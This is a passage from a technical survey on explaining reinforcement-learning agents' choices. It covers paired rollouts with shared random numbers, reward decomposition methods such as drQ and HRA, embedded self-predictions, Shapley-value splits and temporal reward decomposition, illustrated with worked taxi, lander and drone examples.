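A standard error of 0.5 needs n = 2 × 10² / 0.5² = 800 rollouts per action, or 1,600 in total. About 95% of such estimates would fall between 1 and 3. Measuring a difference of 0.2 with the same relative precision would take 80,000 rollouts per action. The same scaling applies to learning algorithms. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) constructs problems in which the number of times an algorithm must try the worse action grows with the inverse square of the gap.

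### Sharing the random numbers

Much of the variation in returns has nothing to do with the action. If heavy traffic would delay the taxi on either trip, it makes sense to compare the two trips in the same traffic. Simulators can do this by using the same random numbers for both rollouts in a pair. If the paired returns have a correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is:

Var(G₁ − G₂) = 10² + 10² − 2ρ × 10² = 200(1 − ρ)

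With ρ = 0.9, the variance falls from 200 to 20. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 then takes 20 / 0.5² = 80 pairs, or 160 rollouts instead of 1,600.

This technique, called common random numbers, is much older than deep reinforcement learning. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) used it to compare actions during training. Each pair needs a new random seed. As *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) explains, the differences are then independent across pairs, so the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

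In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) calculates how many rollouts are saved by pairing them, so that both share the environment's randomness while the policy samples its actions separately in each. If the environment's randomness accounts for a share λ of the variance in returns, it takes 1/(1 − λ) times as many independent rollouts to match the precision of paired ones, which is ten times as many when λ is 0.9. Pairing therefore helps little when most of the variance comes from the policy's own random choices.

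Sharing can even increase the variance of the estimated difference. *DC-Ada* (2026) points out that it reduces the variance only if the covariance between the two returns is positive. Sharing helped if the variance of the differences between paired runs is smaller than the sum of the two returns' separate variances.

The same event must also get the same random number in both rollouts. Suppose that a simulator supplies the numbers in order and the trip to the station uses one extra number, for the queue at the pump. Every later number then shifts by one place, and the two taxis no longer meet the same traffic. Sakib avoids this by attaching each number to a particular event, such as the third use of a certain tool.

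In Moghaddasi's fire simulator, sharing random numbers greatly reduced the noise over a single step. With separate random numbers, the variance of a measured effect was 934 times larger, and in 46.9% of the measurements fighting the fire appeared to make it worse, which the simulator's rules make impossible. Sharing helped much less over whole episodes. In a test for one critic, even 256 replays per action left too much noise to rank an agent's actions. This is probably because the fires being compared soon burn in different places, and the same random numbers then no longer have the same effects.

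Here the shared random numbers serve only to reduce noise in an average. Using one pair of runs to infer what would have happened in a particular past run requires further assumptions.

### Learning only what differs between actions

A model could avoid the trouble caused by the shared part of the future by leaving it out. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, argue that a model that predicts complete futures uses much of its capacity on things no action can change, such as the weather. Anything that is the same for every action doesn't affect which action is better.

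Their model predicts a list of measured quantities, such as positions and speeds, rather than a single return. Let F(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of those quantities after action a. The model learns how far each action departs from a reference average, where ρ(b|s) is now the weight on action b:

κ(s,a) = F(s,a) − Σ_b ρ(b|s) F(s,b)

To produce the training data, the simulator copies each starting state once per action and runs every copy with the same random numbers and the same later actions. If each outcome is the sum of a shared part C and a part E that depends on the action, subtracting the average across the copies removes C from the training data. Using separate random numbers would add 2 Var(C) to the variance of the difference between two outcomes.

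For any reward that is a weighted sum of the measured quantities, with weights w, the difference in expected return is w · [κ(s,a₁) − κ(s,a₂)]. The user can therefore choose the reward after training.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a walking figure. They mixed 64 randomly drifting signals, which no action could affect, into everything the models observed. The task was to pick the best first action from three or five options for rewards the models had not encountered in training. The table compares their model with an equally large model of the complete future and with a critic that learned returns directly:

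| Task | Quotient model | Complete-future model | Direct critic | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 99.98% | 25.2% | 99.0% | 33.3% |
| Reacher | 95.5% | 26.0% | 85.3% | 20% |
| Cheetah | 64.1% | 26.9% | 61.2% | 20% |
| Walker | 31.3% | 29.9% | 26.7% | 20% |

The complete-future model did badly, but the direct critic was nearly as accurate as the quotient model on Cartpole and Cheetah. The quotient model's advantage over an ordinary critic is therefore modest, although, unlike the critic, it needed no examples of rewards in training. On Walker, its squared error was slightly larger than that of a model predicting no effect for any action, so its estimated differences there would be useless as explanations.

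The test conditions also suited the method. The irrelevant signals were large and unaffected by the actions, the rollouts lasted only 12 steps, and the continuation policy acted at random. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for explaining a trained policy over long rollouts.

Training requires a simulator that can restore its state, and anyone who has one can also use it to run rollouts for the decision being explained. The model is more useful when many questions need quick answers. Its estimates also don't show how good either future is. A difference of 2 could mean returns of 12 and 10 or of −98 and −100, and an operator would want to know which.

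### What to report

A difference in expected return is hard to interpret without the discount factor, which can change which action is better. In the taxi example with γ = 0.9, heading for the passenger has an expected return 1.38 higher than refuelling. Without discounting, the direct trip has an expected return of −2 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 14 and the trip through the station has −4 + 20 = 16, so refuelling is better by 2. The continuation policy can also reverse the result, as it did for the back streets.

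A complete statement might read: "Action A returns 2.0 more than action B (95% interval 1.0 to 3.0), with a discount factor of 0.9 and the trained policy acting after the first step." It should also give the two action values, the number of rollouts and the step at which they stopped.

A critic's output has no standard error. Disagreement among several critics captures only part of the uncertainty, because they can share the same mistake. All four of Moghaddasi's critics, for example, exaggerated the differences. If the estimate can't be checked against rollouts, the explanation should describe it as unchecked.

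When decisions are selected for their large estimated gaps, those gaps tend to be overestimated, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Q-learning overestimates action values for the same reason. Estimating the selected gaps again from new rollouts, with new random seeds, removes this bias.

Deciding whether two actions are tied requires a margin, the smallest difference in return that would matter to the user. The person making the comparison should set it before seeing the results. If the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin, the actions are tied for practical purposes. This check is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

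Moghaddasi used this procedure to compare two training methods, with a margin of one percentage point of burn score, a measure of fire damage. The estimated difference was 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.12 to 0.69. The interval excludes zero but stays within the margin, so the difference was detectable but too small to matter. Moghaddasi still did not call the methods equivalent, because half the policies trained with one of them had stopped learning.

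An interval that contains the margin doesn't show whether the difference is larger than the margin. In the sampling example, 80 pairs give a 90% interval of about 1.2 to 2.8, which is entirely above a margin of 1. With only 20 pairs, the interval would be about 0.4 to 3.6. Calling that a tie would be a mistake, since the true difference could easily be 3. The explanation should say that the order is unresolved and that more rollouts are needed. If the actions are in fact tied, more rollouts won't produce a reason for the choice, and the explanation should say that expected return does not favour either one.

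## Splitting the difference by reward type, predicted outcome or input feature

The taxi's return difference was 1.38 in both towns, although only one of the choices risked an empty tank. The operator can tell such cases apart by splitting the return into components, either types of reward or predicted outcomes, and comparing the alternatives on each one. Another approach divides the difference among the policy's inputs, such as the fuel gauge.

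### Keeping reward types apart

Designers usually build a reward by adding several terms together. The taxi's reward, for instance, combines the cost of time, the fares and the penalty for running dry. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the learner these terms as a list instead of a total. Each reward type c then has its own action value Q_c(s,a), which is the expected discounted sum of that reward alone. The continuation policy is the same for every type, so the parts add up to the ordinary action value:

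Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Subtracting type by type gives a list of gains and losses, known as a reward difference explanation:

Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

For the taxi's two towns, the lists are:

| Reward type | First town: passenger minus station | Second town: nearby minus distant passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +1.54 | +1.54 |
| Fare | +1.46 | −0.16 |
| Running dry | −1.62 | 0 |
| Total | +1.38 | +1.38 |

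In the first town, the saved time and the higher expected fare outweigh the risk of running out of fuel. In the second, the saved time outweighs a slightly lower fare.

The list still doesn't show the chance of running dry. A one-in-ten chance of losing 20 on the third step and a certain loss of 2 on that step would both appear as −1.62. The list also depends on how the designer groups the rewards. Merging time and fares into "profit" would be equally correct, but in the second town it would hide the lower fare.

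### Learning the parts

If the policy is already trained, rollouts can record each type of reward separately with almost no extra computation. A critic can also learn one value per reward type, using the policy's own probabilities for the next action. Both methods estimate every part of the return for the same policy.

It is harder to learn the parts during Q-learning, because the policy changes along with them. After each step, the agent moves every Q_c(s,a) towards the target

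r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′)

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ only in the next action a′:

- HRA (hybrid reward architecture) uses the action with the highest Q_c, so a′ can differ from one reward type to another.
- drSARSA (decomposed reward SARSA) uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including any random action it takes to explore.
- drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) uses the action with the highest total, Σ_c Q_c, for every type.

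Suppose that the next state offers two actions. Going left is worth 10 in gold and nothing in treasure, and going right is worth 15 in treasure and nothing in gold. Suppose also that the agent explores 10% of the time by picking one of the two at random. The average future values in the three targets, before discounting, are:

| Algorithm | Gold | Treasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | 15 | 25 |
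| drSARSA | 0.5 | 14.25 | 14.75 |
| drQ | 0 | 15 | 15 |

HRA's total is 25, although neither action is worth more than 15. HRA calculates the gold value as if the agent went left and the treasure value as if it went right. Each value is correct for a policy that pursues only that reward, but no single policy achieves both. HRA therefore tends to overestimate the total, and choosing actions by that total can work arbitrarily badly even with unlimited training. Harm van Seijen and colleagues designed HRA in 2017 to speed up learning, and it did so in two tasks.

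drSARSA's values are correct for an agent that keeps exploring. But people usually switch exploration off after training, and the values then describe a policy that is no longer in use. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because the agent has to try the alternatives to learn what they are worth.

With drQ, every part describes the policy that takes the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part converges, with probability one, to the correct value for the optimal policy under the standard conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent keeps updating every action in every state and that its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. Earlier proofs covered the total. Convergence of the parts is harder to prove because the target for one part depends on all the others, through the choice of a′. Early in training, an update may therefore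 fail to bring a part closer to its final value. The proof shows that this problem disappears after a finite number of updates.

The theorem covers tables with one entry for each state and action, so the neural network version, drDQN, has no such guarantee. The parts also depend on how the policy breaks ties, since an optimal policy can take either of two actions that share the highest total.

### An agent that waited for gold

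Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural versions of all three algorithms on Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasure chests. The grid is small enough to calculate the true value of each part for any policy. The networks trained with drQ and drSARSA learned the optimal policy, and their parts were very close to the true values. HRA failed at the task, and its parts stayed far from the true values of its own policy.

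In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right, into a wall, until the run ended, although moving up would have collected the treasure. The agent's estimate of the treasure reward was similar for every action, but it also expected gold after every action except moving up, which ends the run. Each estimate was calculated as if the agent would later fetch that particular reward. Bumping into the wall left both rewards available, so it always had the highest total.

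The separate parts showed that the agent overvalued moving right because it counted gold it was never going to collect, whereas the total alone would have shown only that it overvalued the move.

### Shortening the list of reasons

Some agents have many reward types; OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list of gains and losses with a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps just enough gains to justify the preference and just enough losses to show why all of those gains are needed.

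Suppose that a spacecraft fires its main engine instead of doing nothing. The differences are +6 for speed, +4 for landing, +1 for staying upright, −5 for fuel and −2 for distance from the pad. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the losses. The disadvantage is 5 + 2 = 7.
2. Find the smallest set of gains that exceeds the disadvantage, starting with the largest gain. Since 6 is not enough and 6 + 4 = 10 is, the critical gains are {6, 4}.
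3. Remove the smallest critical gain. The just-insufficient sum is 10 − 4 = 6.
4. Find the smallest set of losses that exceeds this sum. Since 5 is not enough and 5 + 2 = 7 is, the critical losses are {5, 2}.

The spacecraft fires its engine because of the gains for speed and landing, which are both needed to outweigh the losses in fuel and distance. The explanation omits only the gain for staying upright. The taxi's explanation for the first town can't be shortened, because both gains are needed to outweigh the risk of running out of fuel.

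The idea comes from Khan and colleagues, who assumed the worst possible reward for every term they left out. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the agent's actual estimates, which makes their explanations shorter. Their explanations also show the user the losses.

The method ranks reasons only by size, so it can drop a loss the user cares about. Suppose the differences are +10 for speed, −3 for fuel and −0.5 for crashing. The speed gain alone outweighs both losses, so the just-insufficient sum is 0. The fuel loss alone exceeds that sum, so the explanation leaves out the crash risk. An operator concerned about safety should ask for the crash term to appear every time.

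Juozapaitis and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent about the case where every difference is a gain. They say that both sets are then empty, but their formula requires the critical gains to exceed a disadvantage of 0, so the set of critical gains must contain at least one. An implementation should treat this case separately and report that the chosen action is better in every respect.

### Finding faults in a spacecraft lander

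In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. It also loses points for using fuel and receives shaping rewards, frequent small rewards that guide learning. The shaping rewards depend on its speed, angle, distance from the pad and whether its legs touch the ground.

The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land consistently. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, they fired the engine mainly because of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any effect on this decision or on most others. A designer who cares about safe landings would want to know this, because the shaping rewards are only a means to that end.

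The HRA agent learned to crash. In one state it did nothing instead of firing an engine, and the advantage of doing nothing was lower penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

The HRA agent also assigned large positive values to rewards that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, which sometimes pushed these values slightly above zero early in training. The agent then used the positive values as targets for earlier states, which amplified the error. Nobody could have noticed the error from the total value alone, because the total can correctly be positive.

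### Actor-critic agents

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses the actions and a critic evaluates them. Many such agents choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. The recipe has three steps:

1. Give the critic one output per reward type.
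2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, using only that type of reward.
3. Add up the outputs, with weights if the designer wants them, and use the total to improve the policy.

They applied this to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus becomes an additional reward type, so the reasons given for an action may have to include that it lets the policy act more randomly later.

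SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. Taking the lower estimate for each reward type separately makes the total too low. If one critic estimates 10 and 2 for two reward types and the other estimates 4 and 9, their totals are 12 and 13, but the separate minimums add up to only 6. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore take all the parts from the critic with the lower total. They also use CAGrad, a method that reconciles conflicting updates to a shared network. With both changes, the agent did slightly better than ordinary SAC across eight simulated control tasks, but it did significantly worse without them.

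With continuous actions, there may be no specific alternative to subtract. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a reward type's influence by removing it and checking how much the policy's next improvement step changes. Apart from a constant step size, the influence of type i is:

‖∇ₐQ(s,a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s,a)‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without type i, and ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action. Because the total is a sum, this expression equals the slope of type i's part. A reward type can therefore have a large value but no influence if its value is the same for all nearby actions.

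The measure helped with a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01, then gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made more progress.

In Lunar Lander, they also found that shaping rewards had a large influence throughout training. Their crash values drifted above zero too, although their algorithm was not HRA. Forcing those values to stay negative made them easier to interpret but did not improve the landings.

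A third fault was that the agent's estimates of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown. This happened because the simulator gives the reward only many steps later, and the agent's inputs don't change in the meantime. Adding an input for the time since the spacecraft stopped moving improved the estimates.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the parts describe only the policy the agent has learned. Changing the weights shows how that policy would score under different priorities, but not what an agent trained with those priorities would do. The large effect of shaping rewards in Lunar Lander therefore doesn't prove that an agent trained without them would land differently.

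### Does the split make the policy worse?

Training a critic on separate parts of the return, rather than only on the total, can change what it learns and therefore the policy it trains. For example, if the critic's errors for two reward types are +3 and −3, they cancel in the total, so only a critic trained on the parts would correct them.

Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, tested this on simulated trading in two assets. They trained 30 pairs of agents with the same networks and overall objective. In each pair, one critic learned the total, while the other learned four separate parts covering profit, falls in account value, trading volume and risk.

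In markets where the level of risk changed, the agents with separate parts had lower risk-adjusted returns. Their largest fall in account value was 1.5 percentage points greater, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.9. In stable markets the comparison was inconclusive. The networks were small, and the main comparison did not include a correction for conflicting updates like the one MacGlashan and colleagues used. Still, the experiment shows that making a critic explainable can reduce performance. The safest approach is to train the policy on the total, freeze it, and learn the parts afterwards.

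*TalkToAgent* needs no additional training. A language model identifies the meaningful terms in the reward code and rewrites the code to return them separately. A simulator then runs the existing policy and adds up each term. For the water tanks, the terms are the error in each of the two lower tanks and a small penalty for sudden changes in pump voltage. The system also splits these sums by time step, as Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) do in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*.

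The developers tested code-writing for new policies, but not for rewritten rewards. Users can check that the new terms add up to the original reward at every step. This would catch a missing or duplicated term, but not a misleading name.

Most other recent work reuses the 2019 methods. Saulières lists several studies that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) still presents drQ and the two types of explanation from 2019 as the tools for this purpose.

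### Predicting outcomes instead of rewards

Reward types are of little use in a game where the only reward is for winning. The player would still like to know why the agent attacked on the left, and "it expects to win more often" doesn't answer that. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, have the designer name outcomes that matter, such as damage to each base. The agent learns to predict these outcomes for each action and calculates the action's value from the predictions:

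Q(s,a) = C(F₁(s,a), F₂(s,a), …)

Each F is the expected discounted sum of one named quantity under the agent's policy. C is a neural network that combines these predictions into an action value.

This design computes an action's value only from the predictions, so a difference in value between two actions has to come from a difference in their predictions. If similar predictions were trained alongside an ordinary agent, the agent might not use them. It could predict heavy damage to a base and choose its action for some other reason.

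Training is circular because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. After each step, the agent updates the predictions towards what happened plus the predictions for its best next action. It updates the combining network towards the usual Q-learning target while holding the predictions fixed. Each prediction keeps its original meaning because the agent never adjusts it just to improve the action value.

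Lin and colleagues prove that, in a version that uses tables, the policy becomes optimal and the predictions come as close as desired to the true outcomes. The proof assumes that the agent keeps its targets fixed for long enough between updates. It also assumes that the named outcomes are informative enough that, roughly, two actions with the same predicted outcomes have the same value.

### Sharing out a value that isn't a sum

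Because C can be any smooth function, the value may not be a simple sum of the predictions. Suppose a taxi's value is the number of trips times the average fare. The chosen action leads to 3 trips at 20, worth 60, and the alternative leads to 1 trip at 10, worth 10. How much of the difference of 50 comes from the extra trips depends on which prediction is changed first. The extra trips add 2 × 10 = 20 if the number of trips changes first, and 2 × 20 = 40 if the fare changes first.

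Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that changes all the predictions together in a straight line from the alternative to the chosen action. With x for the predictions after the chosen action and y for those after the alternative, the weight of prediction i is:

wᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂xᵢ)(y + t(x − y)) dt

The contribution of prediction i is wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ). In the example, the average fare along the line is 15 and the average number of trips is 2. The extra trips contribute 15 × 2 = 30 and the higher fare contributes 2 × 10 = 20, which add up to the full difference of 50. The contributions always add up to the full difference, so the agent can also shorten the list to a minimal set of gains, as with reward types. But the split into 30 and 20 is a convention, and another reasonable rule could give a different split.

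### What the predicted outcomes revealed

Lin and colleagues tested the design on Lunar Lander, on balancing a pole on a cart, and on Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. In the first two tasks, their agents learned as well as ordinary deep Q-networks. In Tug of War, an agent with 17 named outcomes won nearly every game against its training opponent. An ordinary network of the same shape, which also passed everything through 17 numbers but was not trained to predict named outcomes, consistently failed. By the end of training, the agents' predictions were close to simulated outcomes in all three tasks.

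Some of the explanations matched common sense. In one Lunar Lander state, the spacecraft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent strongly preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have increased the rotation, and the predicted chance of landing was sufficient to explain this preference. Its slight preference for the main engine over the right engine was based on distance and contact with one leg, a reason Lin and colleagues describe as more arbitrary.

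Other explanations revealed faults in the agent. When the cart was near the right edge of its track, the agent pushed left, and the explanation attributed this to the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the state so that the cart was near the left edge. The agent still pushed left, towards the edge, and the explanation attributed this to the pole's angle. The agent had apparently practised too little near the left edge.

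In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that produce fighting units in a top and a bottom lane. Against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent had enough money to defend against a large attack in the bottom lane, but it bought a single building and lost. Its predictions showed that a larger purchase would protect the base, but that saving the money would lead to more damage in the top lane. Its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack, and Lin and colleagues concluded that it needed to train against a wider range of opponents. A chart of rewards would have shown only an incorrect estimate of the chance of winning.

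They chose these examples themselves and did not test the explanations on users. The method also requires training a new agent with this architecture, so it can't explain a policy that is already in use.

*Compositional Learning for Modular Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Networks* (2025) uses a similar structure, in which several small critics predict named performance metrics and another network combines them into an action value. Its training objective sums the errors in the metrics and the error in the value. If the value error also adjusts the small critics, their outputs could drift from the metrics they are named after, so they would be worth checking against measured values.

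### Sharing the difference among inputs

Reward types and predicted outcomes both concern the future, but an operator may also want to know which inputs account for the difference, for example whether the taxi's choice depended on the fuel gauge. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds this information to reward decomposition. For each reward type, the agent learns a mask that selects the parts of its input relevant to that reward. Training favours masks that keep enough information to predict the reward, discard everything else and overlap as little as possible. Like embedded self-predictions, the masks are learned as part of the agent's own training.

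Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, share out the return difference directly, using Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, each receives the amount by which the earnings change, and the result is averaged over every possible order. In this application the members are input features, and v(C) is the return difference when only the features in the set C are available. The share of feature i, among n features, is:

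φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum covers every set C that leaves out feature i. Suppose that the taxi has two inputs, the fuel gauge and the passenger's position. With neither, the return difference counts as 0. Suppose that it is −2 with only the fuel gauge, 4 with only the position, and 1.38 with both. Then:

φ_fuel = ½(−2 − 0) + ½(1.38 − 4) = −2.31

φ_position = ½(4 − 0) + ½(1.38 + 2) = 3.69

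The passenger's position favours the direct trip, the fuel gauge counts against it, and the shares add up to 1.38. Each share also equals the feature's Shapley value for the chosen action's return minus its Shapley value for the alternative's, because Shapley values are linear.

Shi and colleagues first tried this on a small grid where the best move is always to the right. Averaged over the other moves, the horizontal position received between 2.1 and 3.7 points of the return difference, and the vertical position between −0.8 and 0.4, as expected when moving right changes only the horizontal position. Shapley values for one action's return alone sometimes gave the vertical position the larger share, so subtracting the alternative action's return made the result easier to understand.

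Shi and colleagues' results for a standard taxi simulation are less convincing. In one state, the passenger has reached the destination and the best action is to let them out. Averaged over the alternatives, the four inputs' shares of the return difference are −1.3, −0.4, −0.02 and 0.2, which add up to −1.52. Shi and colleagues assume that having no inputs counts as 0. The shares should then have a positive sum, because the best action has a higher return than the others, so they can't be correct.

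### What happens when an input is missing

To calculate v(C), Shi and colleagues train a separate policy for every set of inputs. Four inputs require 16 policies, including one for the empty set, and 20 inputs require more than a million.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) also point out, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, that training a policy on fewer inputs is a different learning problem. Training may never converge, and even if it does, the new policy may not act as the original would with the same information missing. This matters most when the original policy is flawed, because the new policies may not share its flaws.

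Beechey and colleagues keep the original policy and, when only some inputs are known, average its behaviour over the states it visits that match those inputs. One could average a critic's estimate of the return difference in the same way, which would divide the difference among the inputs without training new policies. The averages may be unreliable for combinations of inputs that the policy rarely encounters.

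They also separate the inputs' effect on behaviour from their effect on returns. In their example, a car follows a road sign at a junction where both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The sign's direction gets all the credit for the right turn but none for the return, which is 8 either way. Because the difference in return between the turns is zero, splitting it among the inputs gives the sign no credit, even though the sign fully explains the choice.

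*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) speeds up this approach with FastSVERL, which trains models to output the Shapley values in a single pass and can keep them up to date as the policy learns. It can also learn from data collected by a different policy. Continuous states remain difficult because the averaging requires an estimate of how often the policy visits each state.

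### What each split requires

| Split | What the designer supplies | What has to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reward types | A reward that is a sum of named terms | Nothing if a simulator is available, otherwise one value per type |
| Embedded self-predictions | Named outcomes that determine an action's value | A new agent |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | Inputs that people can understand | A policy for every set of inputs |

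Of the three, suitable input features are often the hardest to supply. A taxi policy might take fuel level and map position as inputs, which are suitable, but a policy that acts on camera images has thousands of pixels, and splitting the difference among them explains very little. Named outcomes take more work to choose, but Lin and colleagues found that they could usually build them from the simulator's variables or the terms of the reward.

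Splitting the difference into more parts also creates more chances for error. If ten parts each have an independent 95% interval and none of them truly differs between the two actions, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval will exclude zero. The explanation would then include a reason that is only noise. Using 99.5% intervals for the ten parts reduces that chance to about 5%, but these intervals are wider, and making them as narrow as before takes roughly twice as many rollouts.

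## Splitting the difference over time

An operator may also want to know when each gain or loss arrives. In the taxi's first town, the expected discounted rewards at each step are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | −1.00 | −0.90 | 12.96 | 0 | 0 | 11.06 |
| Station | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.73 | 13.12 | 9.68 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | +13.77 | +0.73 | −13.12 | +1.38 |

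The return difference of 1.38 is what remains after two much larger differences nearly cancel. The direct trip is ahead by 13.77 on step 3 and loses almost all of that on step 5, when the trip that refuels first earns its fare. The preference therefore depends on how much the discount factor reduces the value of a fare earned two steps later. With a discount factor above about 0.947, refuelling first has the higher expected return.

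The table for the second town is identical, because a guaranteed fare of 16 has the same expected value as a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Splitting by time alone therefore can't show the risk of an empty tank, but the operator can also split each step by reward type. In the first town, the 13.77 on step 3 consists of +14.58 for the fare, +0.81 for time and −1.62 for an empty tank.

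### One output for each future step

For the taxi, these numbers come from listing every possible run. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict such numbers. Its method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces each action's single value with N + 1 numbers. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at the next N steps, and the last is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards.

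The method relies on the linearity of expectation, which means that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. Applied to the return, this gives:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[r_N₋₁] + E[γᴺr_N + γᴺ⁺¹r_N₊₁ + …]

The rewards don't have to be independent. If collecting a coin now means there is no coin to collect later, the equation still holds.

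The outputs add up to the ordinary action value, so the agent can choose actions as before. Subtracting one action's outputs from another's gives a list of numbers that add up to the difference in expected return.

### Four coins or one treasure

Towers and colleagues illustrate the method with a drone that can fly up or down. Flying down collects four coins worth 1 point each, on steps 2 to 5. Flying up collects a treasure worth 4 points on step 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards are:

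| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Difference | 0 | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.86 | −2.44 | +0.27 |
| Difference without discounting | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0 |

(The entries are rounded, so some don't add up exactly.)

Both routes collect 4 points, so without discounting they tie. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 favours the coins, because three of them arrive before the treasure would. With a factor of 0.95, however, a treasure worth more than about 4.33 points would reverse the preference. The drone's operator could not learn any of this from the two discounted totals, 3.52 and 3.26.

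### The training target

The network learns from one step of experience at a time, as in Q-learning. Suppose that it predicts three separate steps and a remainder, and that the drone has just moved down without earning anything. From its new position, it expects a coin on each of the next four steps, so the correct outputs there are [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86]. The algorithm turns these into a target for the previous state:

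1. Multiply every entry by the discount factor, which gives [0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81].
2. Move every entry one place later, because the previous state is one step further from each reward. The last two entries both fall beyond the third step, so add them together: 0.86 + 0.81 = 1.67.
3. Put the observed reward, 0, in the empty first place.

The target is [0, 0.95, 0.90, 1.67], which adds up to 3.52. If the run has ended, every entry after the observed reward is 0.

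The outputs for the next state must all come from the same next action, so that all the entries describe the same policy. Towers and colleagues use the action with the highest total, as drQ does for reward types. A critic for a frozen policy uses that policy's own next actions instead.

Training compares each output with its own entry in the target. It would be simpler to add up the outputs and train the total, but many different lists have the same total. For the drone, [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] and [3.52, 0, 0, 0, 0] would both count as perfect. If y is the target for the total, the squared error is:

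(q₀ + q₁ + … + q_N − y)²

The squared error in the total has the same slope with respect to every output, equal to twice the error. Training would therefore push all the outputs up or down together, and nothing would tie any of them to a particular step. When Towers and colleagues tried this, the outputs did not converge to the expected reward at each step.

### Covering a longer period

A game can last for thousands of steps, and a separate output for each one would make the network very large. Towers and colleagues let each output cover a group of w steps, so N outputs cover N × w steps. Covering 30 steps takes 30 outputs when w is 1, but six when w is 5. For the drone, two groups of two steps and a remainder give [0.95, 1.76, 0.81] for flying down and [0, 0, 3.26] for flying up. The lists still show that the coins come sooner after flying down, but not the exact step on which each one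 arrives.

The target then uses the rewards from w real steps and the network's outputs for the state that follows them. Those steps can include random exploratory actions, so the grouped predictions may describe the trained policy less accurately. An implementation should follow the paper's definition of the outputs, which sums w discounted rewards for the first group, rather than its training formula, which sums w + 1 undiscounted rewards.

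The groups of time steps don't have to be equal in length. A project at Indiana University is developing a reward timeline, modelled on human learning, that is detailed for the near future and increasingly coarse further ahead, so that an agent can adapt to a new deadline or a different weighting of near and distant rewards without relearning the task. In an explanation, reweighting the predictions shows whether the preference depends on the discount factor but, as with reweighting reward types, not what a retrained policy would do.

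With a simulator, the reward at each step can be averaged over many rollouts, without any training. *TalkToAgent* also uses simulation to split returns over time, but it is based on an approach that simulates only the most probable future. Unlike an average over many runs, a single run of that kind would leave out a crash that happens one time in ten.

### Retraining Atari agents

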